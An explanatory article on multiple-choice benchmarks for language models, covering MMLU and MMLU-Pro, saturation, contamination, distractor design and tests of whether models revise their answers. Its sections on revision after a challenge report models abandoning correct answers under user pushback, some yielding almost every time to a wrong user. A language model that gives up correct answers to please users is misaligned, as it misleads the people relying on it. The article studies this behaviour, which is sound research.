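# Designing benchmarks that test whether language models reassess their answers

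## How multiple-choice tests of language models work

A multiple-choice benchmark is a fixed collection of exam questions with listed answers. Researchers use it to score a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next) by the share of questions it answers correctly. Such benchmarks are easy to run because a short script can compare the model's chosen letter with an answer sheet, and developers have long relied on them to compare models in subjects from law to physics. But a correct letter reveals little about how the model arrived at it. The model may have worked through the problem, or its training text may have contained the question and its answer. Several research groups have tried to distinguish these cases by changing the options of existing questions and retesting the same models.

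### The parts of an item

A multiple-choice *item* consists of a question, called the *stem*, and its options, which together form the *option set*. One stem in *MMLU-Pro+* (2024), a benchmark that Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and Khasahmadi built by altering older items, is "What number multiplied by 4 equals 36?" In its original form, the item has ten options: 11, 10, 12, 6, 15, 9, 7, 8, 13 and 14. The option that earns the mark, 9, is the *key*. The other nine are *distractors*, wrong options meant to attract a solver who has not worked out the answer. An 8 might attract someone with a shaky memory of the times table, but 15 seems unlikely to attract anyone.

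A solver who picks at random among k options is right with probability 1/k. This probability, the *guessing floor*, is 25% with four options and 10% with ten. If questions have different numbers of options, the floor for the whole test is the average of 1/k over all questions.

The floor matters when one reads a score. Suppose a solver knows the answers to a fraction q of the items and guesses blindly on the rest. The expected score is then

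$$s = q + \frac{1-q}{k}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{s - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}.$$

A score of 43.9% on four-option items corresponds to a q of about 25%. The formula is only a first approximation, because a solver who can rule out two of the four options has a 50% chance of guessing correctly, rather than 25%.

### From the model's output to a score

One of the two common ways to read a model's choice is to compare the probabilities it gives to the answer letters. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) ended each prompt with the word "Answer:" and took the most probable next letter among A, B, C and D as the model's choice. The model writes no explanation and cannot decline to answer, because one of the four letters is always counted as its choice. Each prompt could include up to five solved examples before the question (*few-shot*) or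 none (*zero-shot*). The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's model of that year, scored 43.9% with examples and about 37.7% without.

The other way is to let the model write freely and then search its text for the answer. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) used a script that looked for the phrase "answer is" followed by a letter from A to J, then tried a looser pattern, and, if both failed, picked an option at random. As a small side effect, random picking gives a model that doesn't follow the required format a chance-level score, on average, on the items where the script finds nothing.

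With either procedure, the usual score is accuracy, the number of correct choices divided by the number of items. Each answer counts as either right or wrong, so a nearly correct answer scores no higher than an absurd one.

Free writing also allows *chain-of-thought prompting*, in which worked examples or an instruction such as "think step by step" lead the model to write out intermediate steps before its final answer. According to *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026), a model does a limited amount of computation for each piece of text it produces, so it struggles with problems whose number of steps depends on the input. Writing out the steps can help because the model can record a partial result and continue from there. Wang and colleagues found that chain of thought raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o by 19% on their benchmark, but that most models did better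 on the older MMLU when they answered directly. They took this as a sign that MMLU mostly tests knowledge.

*Reasoning models* are language models trained, largely by rewarding correct results, to produce a long chain of thought without being prompted to. Several models can run with this mode on or off, which allows a comparison. In *MMLU Pro* (2026), a ranking by the testing company Vals AI, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 83.86% with the mode on and 79.43% with it off. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 87.26% and 85.59%, and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash scored practically the same in both settings. These gaps understate what written reasoning contributes, because Vals AI gave every model the step-by-step prompt in both settings. Testers also allow reasoning models longer answers. In its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the independent testing company Artificial Analysis limits other models to 16,384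 tokens (pieces of text, often shorter than a word) per answer but gives reasoning models as many as their makers allow. A score therefore means little unless it is reported with the mode and the prompt.

### MMLU and MMLU-Pro

Hendrycks and colleagues introduced the MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) test in 2020. Students collected its 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects from free online sources, including practice questions for medical licensing and graduate admission exams. The three smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to the 25% expected from random guessing. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated, partly by educated guess, that experts would score about 89.8%.

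Models closed most of that gap in under three years, but progress on the test nearly stopped after GPT-4 scored 86.4% in March 2023. Wang and colleagues report that the leading models of early and mid 2024 all scored between 86% and 87%, and that GPT-4o, a clear improvement on other tests, reached only 87.4%. They suspected three causes. With only three wrong options per question, models might find the answer through shortcuts rather than understanding. Most questions required knowledge but little reasoning, and some had a wrong answer key or no correct answer, which put a full score out of reach.

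MMLU-Pro, a replacement for MMLU, has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, with up to ten options per question. It leaves out 5,886 MMLU questions that most of a panel of eight small models had answered correctly, and adds harder ones from other collections. GPT-4-Turbo drafted the extra wrong options. The average question has 9.47 options, and 83% have ten, so random guessing would score slightly above 10%. GPT-4o scored 72.6%, nine percentage points above GPT-4-Turbo, compared with a lead of one point on MMLU.

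The lower guessing floor accounts for two or three of the fifteen points in GPT-4o's fall from 87.4% to 72.6%. By the formula above, 87.4% on four options corresponds to a q of about 83%, and a solver with that q would score about 85% on MMLU-Pro. The rest of the fall must come from harder questions and more tempting distractors. Wang and colleagues changed both at once, so their effects can't be separated using the two scores alone.

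Models used up most of MMLU-Pro's headroom in little more than two years. On 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led the Vals AI ranking with 92.38%, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with 91.59%. Vals AI has since archived the benchmark and no longer runs new models on it, so the ranking does not include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis had already dropped MMLU-Pro from its main index in version 4.0, as VentureBeat reported. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) also removed GPQA Diamond, a hard multiple-choice science test, and none of the nine evaluations in version 5.0.1 is multiple-choice. The original MMLU is even less relevant now. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), several leading models have passed 90% on it, and the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no MMLU score.

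### Saturation and contamination

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models score so close to its ceiling, and to each other, that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned the closeness into a number. They take the highest score and the fifth highest, s₁ and s₅, and divide the gap by its standard error, the size of gap that chance alone would typically produce:

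$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\mathrm{SE}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}.$$

S approaches 1 as the gap becomes indistinguishable from noise, and the authors consider a value of 0.7 or more high. Of the 60 benchmarks they examined, 29 reached that threshold.

Vals AI's five best scores on MMLU-Pro range from 90.22% to 92.38%, which gives a saturation index S of about 0.72. This value depends on how the standard error is computed. Akhtar and colleagues treat a test of n items as if it had only √n, so that very large tests do not dominate the comparison. If the formula uses all 12,032 items, the same five scores give an S of practically zero. When Akhtar and colleagues compared the two conventions, the ranking of benchmarks barely changed, but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same band. A simpler reason to call MMLU-Pro saturated is that the leading score is less than eight points below the maximum. Saturation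 is not always a defect, because if the items are sound, it may mean that models have mastered the task, as Akhtar and colleagues point out.

*Contamination* is the presence of test items in a model's training data. MMLU was at risk of it from the start because its questions came from public web pages and the finished test was also put online. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish this from a milder problem, *task contamination*, in which the training data contain many examples of the same kind of task but not the test items. They compare a model that has seen three school mathematics problems of a certain type with one that has seen ten thousand. The first model may still have to work out the next problem, while the second may only need to complete a familiar pattern.

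Both problems push designers to write new questions, which help for a while. But experts have to write and check them, and they also become less useful over time. Designers can also keep the questions secret. Artificial Analysis doubled the weight of private test sets in its index in September 2026 to make gaming harder. However, Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, though their sample included only four private ones.

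Altering existing items takes less work than writing new ones. The designer keeps a stem that others have already vetted and changes what surrounds it, often with a script. If the change alters the correct answer, a model that has only memorized the original answer will get the item wrong. Because results for the original item exist or are easy to obtain, the designer can compare the new score with them. Altered items can also leak into training data once published, so the protection against contamination is temporary.

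### Shortcuts and "higher-order reasoning"

A *shortcut* is a cue that leads to the key without the reasoning the item is meant to test. Nwadike and colleagues discuss a common-sense test question that asks where Sammy might go if he wanted to be where the people were. The options are a race track, populated areas, the desert, an apartment and a roadblock. The association between "people" and "populated" is enough to pick the key without reasoning about Sammy. Whether that counts as a shortcut depends on the item's purpose. In a vocabulary test, the examiner would want to measure that same association.

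Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues contrast shortcuts with *higher-order reasoning*, which they describe as complex cognitive processes "such as analysis, synthesis, and evaluation of multiple pieces of information". They cite the taxonomy of educational objectives that the psychologist Benjamin Bloom and co-workers published in 1956 to help teachers plan courses and exams. Analysis, synthesis and evaluation are the top three of its six levels, above knowledge, comprehension and application.

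This is a loose definition for a benchmark. It gives no rule for deciding whether an item requires higher-order reasoning, and a correct answer doesn't show whether the model used any. The authors argue that an item with two correct options requires such reasoning because it forces a model to judge several statements independently. But the altered arithmetic item asks a solver to notice that 36/4 equals 9, which few teachers would call synthesis.

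Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning more strictly, as a search through intermediate states in which both the choice of the next step and the decision to stop depend on what the search has found so far. A fixed procedure does not qualify, however many steps it has, and neither does recalling that four nines are thirty-six. They argue that a correct final answer is never sufficient evidence of reasoning, since memory or association could have produced the same answer, and they want researchers to examine the written steps as well.

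### Comparing an item with its altered version

The experiments on altered items use a *paired comparison*. A researcher gives the same model an original item and its altered version, under the same prompt and scoring rule, and compares the results. Because the stem is the same or nearly the same, the difficulty of the subject has little effect on the difference between the two results. Comparing MMLU with MMLU-Pro doesn't control for difficulty in this way, because many of the questions differ.

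Each pair has four possible outcomes: right both times, wrong both times, right then wrong, and wrong then right. The change in accuracy depends only on the difference between how often the last two occur. If 15 items in 100 go from right to wrong and 5 go the other way, accuracy falls by ten points, although the model's result changed on 20 items. The two averages alone don't show how many results changed. Altering an item may also change its guessing floor. *MMLU-Pro+* adds two options to the arithmetic item, which lowers its floor from 10% to 8.3%.

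Paired designs remain in use. AA-Symmetry, one of six tests in Artificial Analysis' *Decision Index v2.1*, presents several forms of the same question to models that return a probability for every option. The forms move or reword the options or negate the question. A question scores 0 if the most probable option changes between forms. Otherwise, Artificial Analysis corrects that option's probability in each form for chance, using the formula for q above, and subtracts the range of the corrected values from 1. With four options, probabilities of 0.9 in one form and 0.7 in another give a score of 0.73. The score depends only on consistency, so a model could get a perfect score with a wrong answer if that answer's probability stayed the same in every form.

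AA-Symmetry keeps the substance of a question intact and tests whether the answer stays the same. Other alterations change what a solver has to consider, and the arithmetic item can illustrate four of them. A designer can replace the distractors 13 and 15 with better ones, such as 32, 40 and 144, which result from subtracting, adding and multiplying instead of dividing. The designer can also add a second correct option, such as 36/4, along with one that reads "Both 9 and 36/4 are correct". A third alteration is to remove the key, 9, from the options. The fourth leaves the options unchanged and adds misleading text to the stem, such as a remark that a classmate is sure the answer is 8.

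## What it means for a model to reassess an answer

Reassessing an answer means reconsidering it and changing it if and only if there is a reason to. Researchers use the term for three different things a language model might do, and a test of one reveals little about the others.

### Three senses of the word

*Revision within a response* happens while the model is writing. It might propose 8 as the answer to the arithmetic item, work out that 8 × 4 is 32, and settle on 9. A researcher can observe this only by reading the model's written reasoning or by stopping the model partway and asking for its current answer.

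In *revision in a later turn*, the model gives an answer, the user objects or supplies something new, and the model either keeps its answer or changes it. The earlier answer is still part of the text the model reads.

In *fresh answering*, the model has no earlier answer to reassess. When a paired comparison uses separate runs, the model answers the altered item with no memory of the original, and only the researcher sees both answers.

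Most benchmarks that alter options test how a model answers the altered question afresh, though the papers describing them often use wording that suggests a conversation. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues add a second correct option and count how often a model "stayed" on its earlier choice. They call this measure the Shortcut Selection Ratio and treat a high value as a sign of a limited ability to "reassess". But they describe no run in which a model sees its earlier choice. A model that picks the same option in both runs has given the same answer to two separate questions. A right answer in a fresh run also doesn't show whether the model revised its answer while writing.

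### Three imagined solvers

Three imagined solvers show how much the tests' results can differ. The *checker* accurately evaluates every option once and never revises its answer. The *associator* links each stem to one familiar answer and picks that answer if it is available. The *switcher* changes its answer whenever the options change, picking whichever option is new.

A test of fresh answering could use the arithmetic item with two extra options, 36/4 and "Both 9 and 36/4 are correct". The checker correctly picks the combined option, while the associator picks 9. The switcher can't directly identify the added options in a separate run, but it might detect the combined option from its unusual wording. It would then be right on this item but wrong on any item whose added pair is false.

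Suppose a researcher tests revision in a later turn by first showing the solvers the options 11, 10, 12 and a *none-option*, a printed option such as "None of the other answers". All three choose the none-option, the associator because it can't find 9. The researcher then adds either 36/4, which is correct, or 8, which is wrong. The checker and the associator keep their answer in both cases and the switcher changes in both, so none of them responds to whether the new option is correct.

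No solver would show any revision within a response either, although the checker would get a perfect score on an ordinary exam.

| Solver | Revises within a response | Changes after a correct addition | Changes after a wrong addition | Right on the altered item in a fresh run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker | No | No | No | Yes |
| Associator | No | No | No | Only if the familiar answer is still the key |
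| Switcher | No | Yes | Yes | Only if the new option is the key |

The checker matters most for reading these benchmarks. It passes the test that most of them use, and it never reassesses anything.

### Revision within a response

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me check" after they have reached an answer. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how often the answer then changes. They collected 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems, and used another language model to mark every point where a response arrived at a candidate answer. In over 90% of cases, the reasoning between one candidate and the next left the answer unchanged. Changes from wrong to right mostly made up less than 2% of cases. The text after the first candidate used between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5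 points.

These figures measure the ability to revise less well than they seem to, because a model can't correct an answer that is already right. A better measure is the share of wrong first answers that a model corrects. *AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports this share for eleven recent models on 400 rebus puzzles, which encode a word or phrase in pictures, positions and sounds. Qwen 3.8 Max corrected 22.8% of its wrong first answers and abandoned 5.9% of its right ones, so its accuracy rose from 50.0% to 58.4%. The other ten models corrected between 3.1% and 15.8%. Accuracy rose for all eleven models, but by less than three percentage points for six of them.

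Many failures came after the model had identified a problem. Depending on the model, 33% to 67% of responses that pointed out a conflict between the answer and the clues contained no effective revision afterwards. Models also dropped better interpretations after finding them. Doubao 2.1 Pro dropped 653 of the 1,084 it found.

Both studies rely on candidate answers that the model wrote down. Another method is to interrupt the reasoning after each step and force the model to answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) uses this method and reports that in about half of the multiple-choice examples, the answer never differed from the one the model gave with no reasoning, so the written reasoning had no effect on the choice.

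When models change course, the result isn't always better. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Ribeiro, 2026) analysed over a million responses, mostly from small Qwen and Llama models at successive stages of training, and used GPT-4o to mark those that switched strategy partway. About 6.3% did. For the smallest model, only 2.57% of the responses with a switch were correct, compared with 16.44% of the rest. Most of this gap comes from the mix of tasks, because over 80% of the switches occurred on sliding-block puzzles that the model almost never solved anyway. On maths problems alone, the figures were 14.4% and 32.7%, and comparing responses to the same problem reduced the difference to about eight percentage points. The remaining difference doesn't prove that switching does harm, since a model may switch because its attempt is already failing.

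Prompting the same model to reconsider worked better. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro ran each problem a second time with an added cue that began "Wait, we need to reconsider", and accuracy on maths rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Although 50,574 wrong answers became right, 23,500 right answers became wrong.

A model that leaves an error standing may not know better, or it may know better and carry on regardless. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by placing the same error, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own response. If the model reaches the right answer in a share *a*(user) of the first kind of case and *a*(own) of the second, its *blind spot* is

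$$B = 1 - \frac{a_{\text{own}}}{a_{\text{user}}}.$$

A value of 0 means the source of the error makes no difference, and a value of 1 means the model never corrects the error in its own text. The average over 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%, while reasoning models had small or negative values. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. It raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy with reasoning mode off from 11.7% to 86.8%, slightly above its score with the mode on.

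These models could often fix an error but did not initiate corrections in their own text. The size of the effect depends on the planted errors, some of which were very easy to spot. When Tsui presented models' own errors as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may not have known enough to fix the rest.

### Revision after a challenge

Early experiments with a second turn found that models often replaced right answers with wrong ones. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, review their answer, and then answer again based on the review, all without outside information. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, one round of review lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 38.1%. GPT-4's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5%.

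Earlier papers had reported large gains from similar procedures. Huang and colleagues found that those experiments had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so a model that was already right never had to revise its answer. With this help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Guessing could account for most of the rise. Each question has five options, so a solver that was wrong at first and then tried two of the remaining four would find the correct answer half the time, which alone would raise accuracy to 87.9%.

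*Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when a user expresses doubt. In the 67,640 conversations of its FlipFlop experiment, ten models answered a classification question and then faced one of five challenges. On average, the models changed 46% of their answers, and their accuracy fell by 17 points.

How often models changed their answers depended heavily on the wording of the challenge. After "Are you sure?", they changed 24.8% of their right answers and 36.4% of their wrong ones. After "I don't think so, are you sure?", they changed 54.4% and 68.9%. Both rates rose by about thirty points, but the gap between them grew only from 11.6 to 14.5 points, so the blunter challenge made models change their answers much more often but hardly any more selectively. Accuracy fell even though models changed a larger share of their wrong answers, because most first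 answers were right.

Whether a challenge is a good reason to change depends on how much information it carries. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) uses Bayes' rule as an idealised standard for this. Suppose a model is 90% confident in its answer, and users object three times as often to wrong answers as to right ones. An objection then lowers the odds that the answer is right from 9:1 to 3:1. The model should lower its confidence to 75% but keep its answer.

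Newer experiments still find that models change their answers too often. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), a neutral "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers, and a false counter-claim changed 15% to 34%. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports that models are biased towards their own first choice but also give too much weight to advice that opposes it.

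A model that rarely changes its answer when a user challenges it may be good at judging challenges or may be ignoring them. A benchmark can distinguish the two only if the user is sometimes right. *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on questions that each model consistently got right or consistently got wrong. A simulated user pushed for a wrong answer where the model was right, and for the right answer where it was wrong, using the same wording in both cases.

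Llama 3.3 70B gave way in 96% to 100% of conversations whether the user was right or wrong. If Basta and colleagues had tested only valid corrections, it would have looked like the best model of the seven. GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro gave way to a wrong user at most 25% of the time, and mostly changed their answers when the user was right. To summarise each pair of rates, the authors use a measure from signal detection theory,

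$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where H is the share of conversations in which the model gives way to a right user, F is the share in which it gives way to a wrong one, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of 0 means that the model gives way equally often in both situations. The two GPT-6 models scored between 1.5 and 1.8, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and three small Ministral models stayed below 0.9.

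Basta and colleagues also instructed models to change an answer only if the evidence held up on a second look. When the user claimed authority, this reduced how often Llama gave in to a wrong user from 97% to 11%, but it also reduced how often Llama accepted valid corrections from 99% to 38%. Reporting only the first result would have made the instruction look almost completely effective.

### The change-difference score

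In that experiment, the two rates come from different questions, and the questions a model gets wrong are probably harder. Adding an option instead of objecting allows both rates to be measured on the same question.

The model first answers the arithmetic question, choosing from 11, 10, 12 and "none of the above". In the next turn, the researcher presents one more option and asks whether the model wants to keep its answer or change it. The new option is 36/4 in one conversation and 8 in another that begins identically. In a control conversation, the researcher adds no option and only asks the model to check its answer, which shows how often the model changes its answer without a new option.

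Whether the result is meaningful depends on three details. The first option set must leave out every correct answer, because a model that has already chosen 9 has no reason to switch to 36/4. The correct option added later should look different from the published key. If the researcher added 9, the associator would choose it through familiarity alone and pass. The wording should also be neutral, since a user who mentions an option may seem to be recommending it. *BeliefScope* (2026) raises this problem with existing benchmarks that present new evidence and user pressure together, because their results can't show which one changed the answer.

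The researcher counts a change whenever the model adopts the added option, and records moves to any other option separately. The *change-difference score* is

$$D = P(\text{change} \mid \text{correct addition}) - P(\text{change} \mid \text{wrong addition}).$$

Suppose three models each answer 200 items under both conditions:

| Model | Changes after a correct addition | Changes after a wrong addition | D |
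|---|---|---|---|
| A | 160 (80%) | 30 (15%) | 0.65 |
| B | 190 (95%) | 180 (90%) | 0.05 |
| C | 20 (10%) | 10 (5%) | 0.05 |

Model B accepts more correct new options than model A, but only because it accepts nearly every new option. Model C almost never changes its answer. Whether the new option is correct has little effect on B's or C's answers. With 200 items, the margin of error on B's score is about 0.05, so B may not be distinguishing correct options from incorrect ones at all.

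A little algebra shows why compliance drops out of the score. Assume that a model recognises whether the added option is correct on a fraction r of items and acts accordingly. On the remaining items it can't tell, and it changes with probability b either way. Then

$$P(\text{change} \mid \text{correct}) = r + (1-r)b, \qquad P(\text{change} \mid \text{wrong}) = (1-r)b,$$

and subtracting gives D = r. The willingness to go along with a suggestion, b, cancels. Its value can still be recovered from the second equation: about 0.43 for model A, 0.95 for B and 0.05 for C. Since B and C have the same D and opposite habits, a researcher should report both rates alongside the difference. The derivation assumes that a model recognises correct and wrong additions equally often, which real models may not do.

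Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, ran an experiment close to this one with 17 models and three sets of medical questions. Each model first chose between a wrong option and "None of the Above". If it chose the latter, the researchers offered either the correct answer or another wrong one and asked whether it wanted to stick or switch. On MedQA, which draws on US medical licensing exams, the results included these:

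| Model | Switched to a correct option | Switched to a wrong option | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93.1% | 4.2% | 88.9 |
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 15.4% | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.8% | 38.5% | 53.2 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 47.7% | 49.2% | −1.5 |

The first three models accepted correct options at nearly the same rate and differed mainly in how often they accepted wrong ones. Across all 17 models, the difference between the two rates averaged about 29 points. Harder material also reduced this difference. On clinical cases from the journal JAMA and its sister journals, GPT-5.2 accepted 20.1% of wrong options, and its difference fell to 72.8 points.

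These scores are limited measures of reassessment. Guo, Yan and colleagues offered the published key as the correct option, so some of the switches may reflect familiarity with the question. Each model's score also covers only the items on which it first chose "None of the Above", so the models did not all face the same questions. The models had to answer without written reasoning, so the scores don't cover how they would do with it.

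The paper calls behaviour like that of Qwen 3 32B *blind switching* and suggests that it may come from a tendency to agree with users. Random choice fits the results better. A model that tended to agree would accept most suggestions of both kinds, as model B does, but three Qwen 3 models of different sizes accepted just under half of each. In a related test on MedQA, the same three models kept a correct answer through a full series of wrong suggestions about 6% of the time, which is roughly the chance of tossing four heads in a row. The much smaller Qwen 3 4B had a difference of 35.8 points, so the larger models may have had trouble with the format of the question rather than with the medicine.

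## Wrong options: how they are written, checked and pooled

The change-difference score depends on which wrong option the researcher adds. If that option is absurd, almost any model will reject it and appear discerning. Ordinary multiple-choice items have the same weakness, because a solver can find the correct answer by eliminating poor distractors. Exam designers have studied this problem in tests for people for decades, and their findings help explain what a model's score measures.

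### What makes a distractor work

A distractor works if it attracts solvers who lack the knowledge an item tests and is clearly wrong to those who have it. An option that attracts nobody might as well be missing. If an option mainly attracts the best-informed solvers, it may be correct, or the question may be ambiguous.

Tarrant, Ware and Mohammed (2009), in *An assessment of functioning and non-functioning distractors in multiple-choice questions*, counted a distractor as working if at least 5% of examinees chose it and the weakest 27% of examinees chose it more often than the strongest 27%. By this standard, 52.2% of the 1,542 distractors in seven nursing exams worked. Another 10.2% were never chosen, and only 13.8% of the four-option items had three working distractors.

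Items with more working distractors were usually harder. In one exam, 94% of students answered correctly when no distractor worked, compared with 60% when all three did. Items with more working distractors also separated strong students from weak ones better, but Tarrant and colleagues warn that this is partly circular, since they count a distractor as working only if it separates the two groups.

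The 5% threshold is a convention, and the results depend heavily on it. *Rarely selected distractors in high stakes medical multiple-choice examinations* reports that 2.8% of 737 five-option items had four working distractors at a 5% threshold, but 30.3% did at a 1% threshold. The count also depends on who takes the test. If 95% of examinees choose the key, at most one distractor can reach 5%, however well written the others are. The same item may therefore have several working distractors for small language models and none for a leading one.

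### Rules from exam design

*A Review of Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Guidelines for Classroom Assessment* (Haladyna, Downing and Rodriguez, 2002) compiles 31 rules for writing items and compares them with 27 textbooks and 27 research studies and reviews. According to an online summary, *Haladyna (2002)*, item writers should make every distractor plausible and base distractors on students' typical errors. They should also avoid clues to the correct answer, such as "always" or "never" in the distractors, words repeated from the stem, and grammar that fits only one option.

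Some clues come from comparing the options. *Creating multiple-choice items for testing student learning* (Haladyna, 2022) gives the example of a question about condiments for kebabs with the options "Salt and pepper", "Sugar and spice", "Salt and spice" and "Spice and pepper". Sugar appears only once, so a student who knows nothing about kebabs may discard "Sugar and spice" as the odd one out.

Haladyna also advises against trick items, such as a question about the origin of Panama hats that offers Panama as an option. A teacher may find this unfair because the wording misleads students, but a benchmark designer may include Panama for that reason, to detect answers based on word association. Panama still meets the definition of a working distractor, since a solver who knows where the hats come from will reject it.

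Research on human exams favors fewer answer options, the opposite of the trend in recent benchmarks. Rodriguez's 2005 meta-analysis of 27 articles from 80 years of research recommended three options, one correct and two plausible but wrong. Ohio State University's *How Many Options Should a Multiple-choice Question Have?* (2018) quotes his practical reason: in most cases only three are feasible. In a later summary, Rodriguez (2014) reports that going from five or four options to three had little or no effect on difficulty, discrimination (how well items separate strong from weak students) or the reliability of scores. Tarrant and colleagues give the average effects of going from four to three: the share of correct answers rose by about 0.04, discrimination by 0.03 and reliability by 0.02. The removed option was usually one that few test-takers chose.

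Fewer options make blind guessing more successful, but Haladyna considers this threat overrated. On a long test, lucky and unlucky guesses largely cancel out, and the formula for q in the first section can correct for the rest, but not for elimination. The 480 five-option items in *An investigation into the optimal number of distractors in single-best answer exams* had an average of 1.82 working distractors, meaning distractors chosen by at least 5% of students. Of these items, 14.2% had none and only 7.1% had all four. A solver who could discard every non-working distractor and guessed among the remaining options would have a 1/(1 + w) chance of success on an item with w working distractors. Averaged over these items, that chance is about 45%, compared with 20% for blind guessing.

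Language models can read long option lists without running out of exam time, so a designer has less reason to stop at three. In *Prune 'n Predict*, Vishwakarma, Mishler and colleagues (2025) gave three models 15-option questions from TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions. As the researchers removed wrong options at random, one at a time, accuracy rose almost steadily. Some of this rise is automatic, because each removal also improves the odds of a blind guess.

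### An item in which every wrong answer has a cause

A good way to ensure that distractors are plausible is to derive each one from a specific mistake. Take the stem "A jacket costs £80. Its price rises by 25%, and the new price then falls by 25%. What does the jacket cost now?" The following option set has one distractor for each of four errors:

| Option | Calculation | Error |
|---|---|---|
| £60 | 80 × 0.75 | Leaves out the rise |
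| £75 | 80 × 1.25 × 0.75 | None (this is the key) |
| £80 | 80 + 20 − 20 | Takes both percentages of the original price |
| £100 | 80 × 1.25 | Stops after the rise |
| £125 | 80 × 1.25 × 1.25 | Treats the fall as another rise |

With these options, a wrong answer suggests what the model may have misunderstood. A single choice of £80 could still be a guess, but if the model also picks the unchanged price when the item uses other prices and percentages, it is much more likely to have misunderstood percentages. Adding £3 as a sixth option would lower the guessing floor from 20% to 16.7%, but models would probably never choose it, and it wouldn't help the designer identify a mistake.

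### Where distractors come from

The errors in the jacket item come from a guess about how people reason. In *Multiple-Choice Item Distractor Development Using Topic Modeling Approaches*, Shin, Guo and Gierl (2019) instead extracted misconceptions from students' written answers. They used topic modelling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. This method requires many student answers, and errors that are common among students may not mislead a language model. Collecting wrong answers from models avoids the second problem. One multiple-choice version of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, uses incorrect answers that language models had given to the same problems.

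Borrowing answers from other questions is the easiest way to produce wrong options. *From Understanding to Generation* (Hangya, Küch and Gold, 2025) illustrates its main weakness with a trivia question asking for the first European country to abolish capital punishment. The listed answer is Norway and the borrowed distractors are "Chicago Bears", "Ballet" and "6", so a solver only has to know that Norway is a country. A language model asked to write distractors for the same question produced Germany, Italy and Poland.

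The crude distractors are good enough for some purposes. Hangya and colleagues wanted to track eight small models during training with little compute. On the trivia questions, multiple-choice scores had an average correlation with free-text scores of 0.86 with borrowed distractors and 0.87 with model-written ones. But a test that is adequate for tracking a small model's progress may be far too easy to tell two strong models apart.

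Plausible distractors carry a different risk, which is that they may be correct. Italy is a doubtful distractor in the trivia question because its 1889 penal code abolished the death penalty for ordinary crimes more than a decade before Norway did, although a later government restored it. The more closely an option resembles a correct answer, the more carefully someone has to check that it is wrong.

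In *Difficulty-Controllable Cloze Question Distractor Generation*, Kang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) generated distractors for English exercises in which students choose a word to fill a blank. To produce tempting errors, they trained a model to fill the blanks correctly, deleted the words in the passage that it had relied on most, and used its new answers as distractors. A separate model wrote more distractors in the style of the original exams. GPT-4o mini then checked whether any of the distractors fitted the blank as well as the real answer, and this check removed 21.31% of them. The true share of faulty distractors may be higher or lower, since the checker was itself a language model.

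Designers now let models write the distractors for whole benchmarks, as in *SciCustom* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which turns existing scientific questions and answers into multiple-choice tests. However, in *A Survey on Automated Distractor Evaluation in Multiple-Choice Tasks*, Benedetto, Taslimipoor and Buttery (2025) found no agreement on how to evaluate generated distractors, and some of the measures in use do not match how distractors perform in real exams.

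### How MMLU-Pro went from four options to ten

GPT-4-Turbo wrote MMLU-Pro's extra options. Some questions from outside MMLU came with only a solution or a short answer, so the model first wrote three wrong options for each of these. It then wrote six more options for every question.

Wang and colleagues checked the items in two rounds. In the first, experts verified the answers and discarded unsuitable questions, such as those that asked for a proof or depended on a missing image. In the second, Gemini 1.5 Pro reassessed all the options to find *false negatives*, correct options that an item counts as wrong, and experts reviewed the ones it flagged. The reviewers recorded 2,266 false negatives, roughly one for every five questions in the finished benchmark, and 1,953 of them were in questions from MMLU. They removed these options without replacing them, so some questions have fewer than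 ten options.

Given these numbers, such a check is necessary, but this one was incomplete. In the second round, people reviewed only the options that Gemini had flagged, so a correct option that both GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini considered wrong could have remained among the wrong options. A strong model that chose it would then lose a mark for a right answer.

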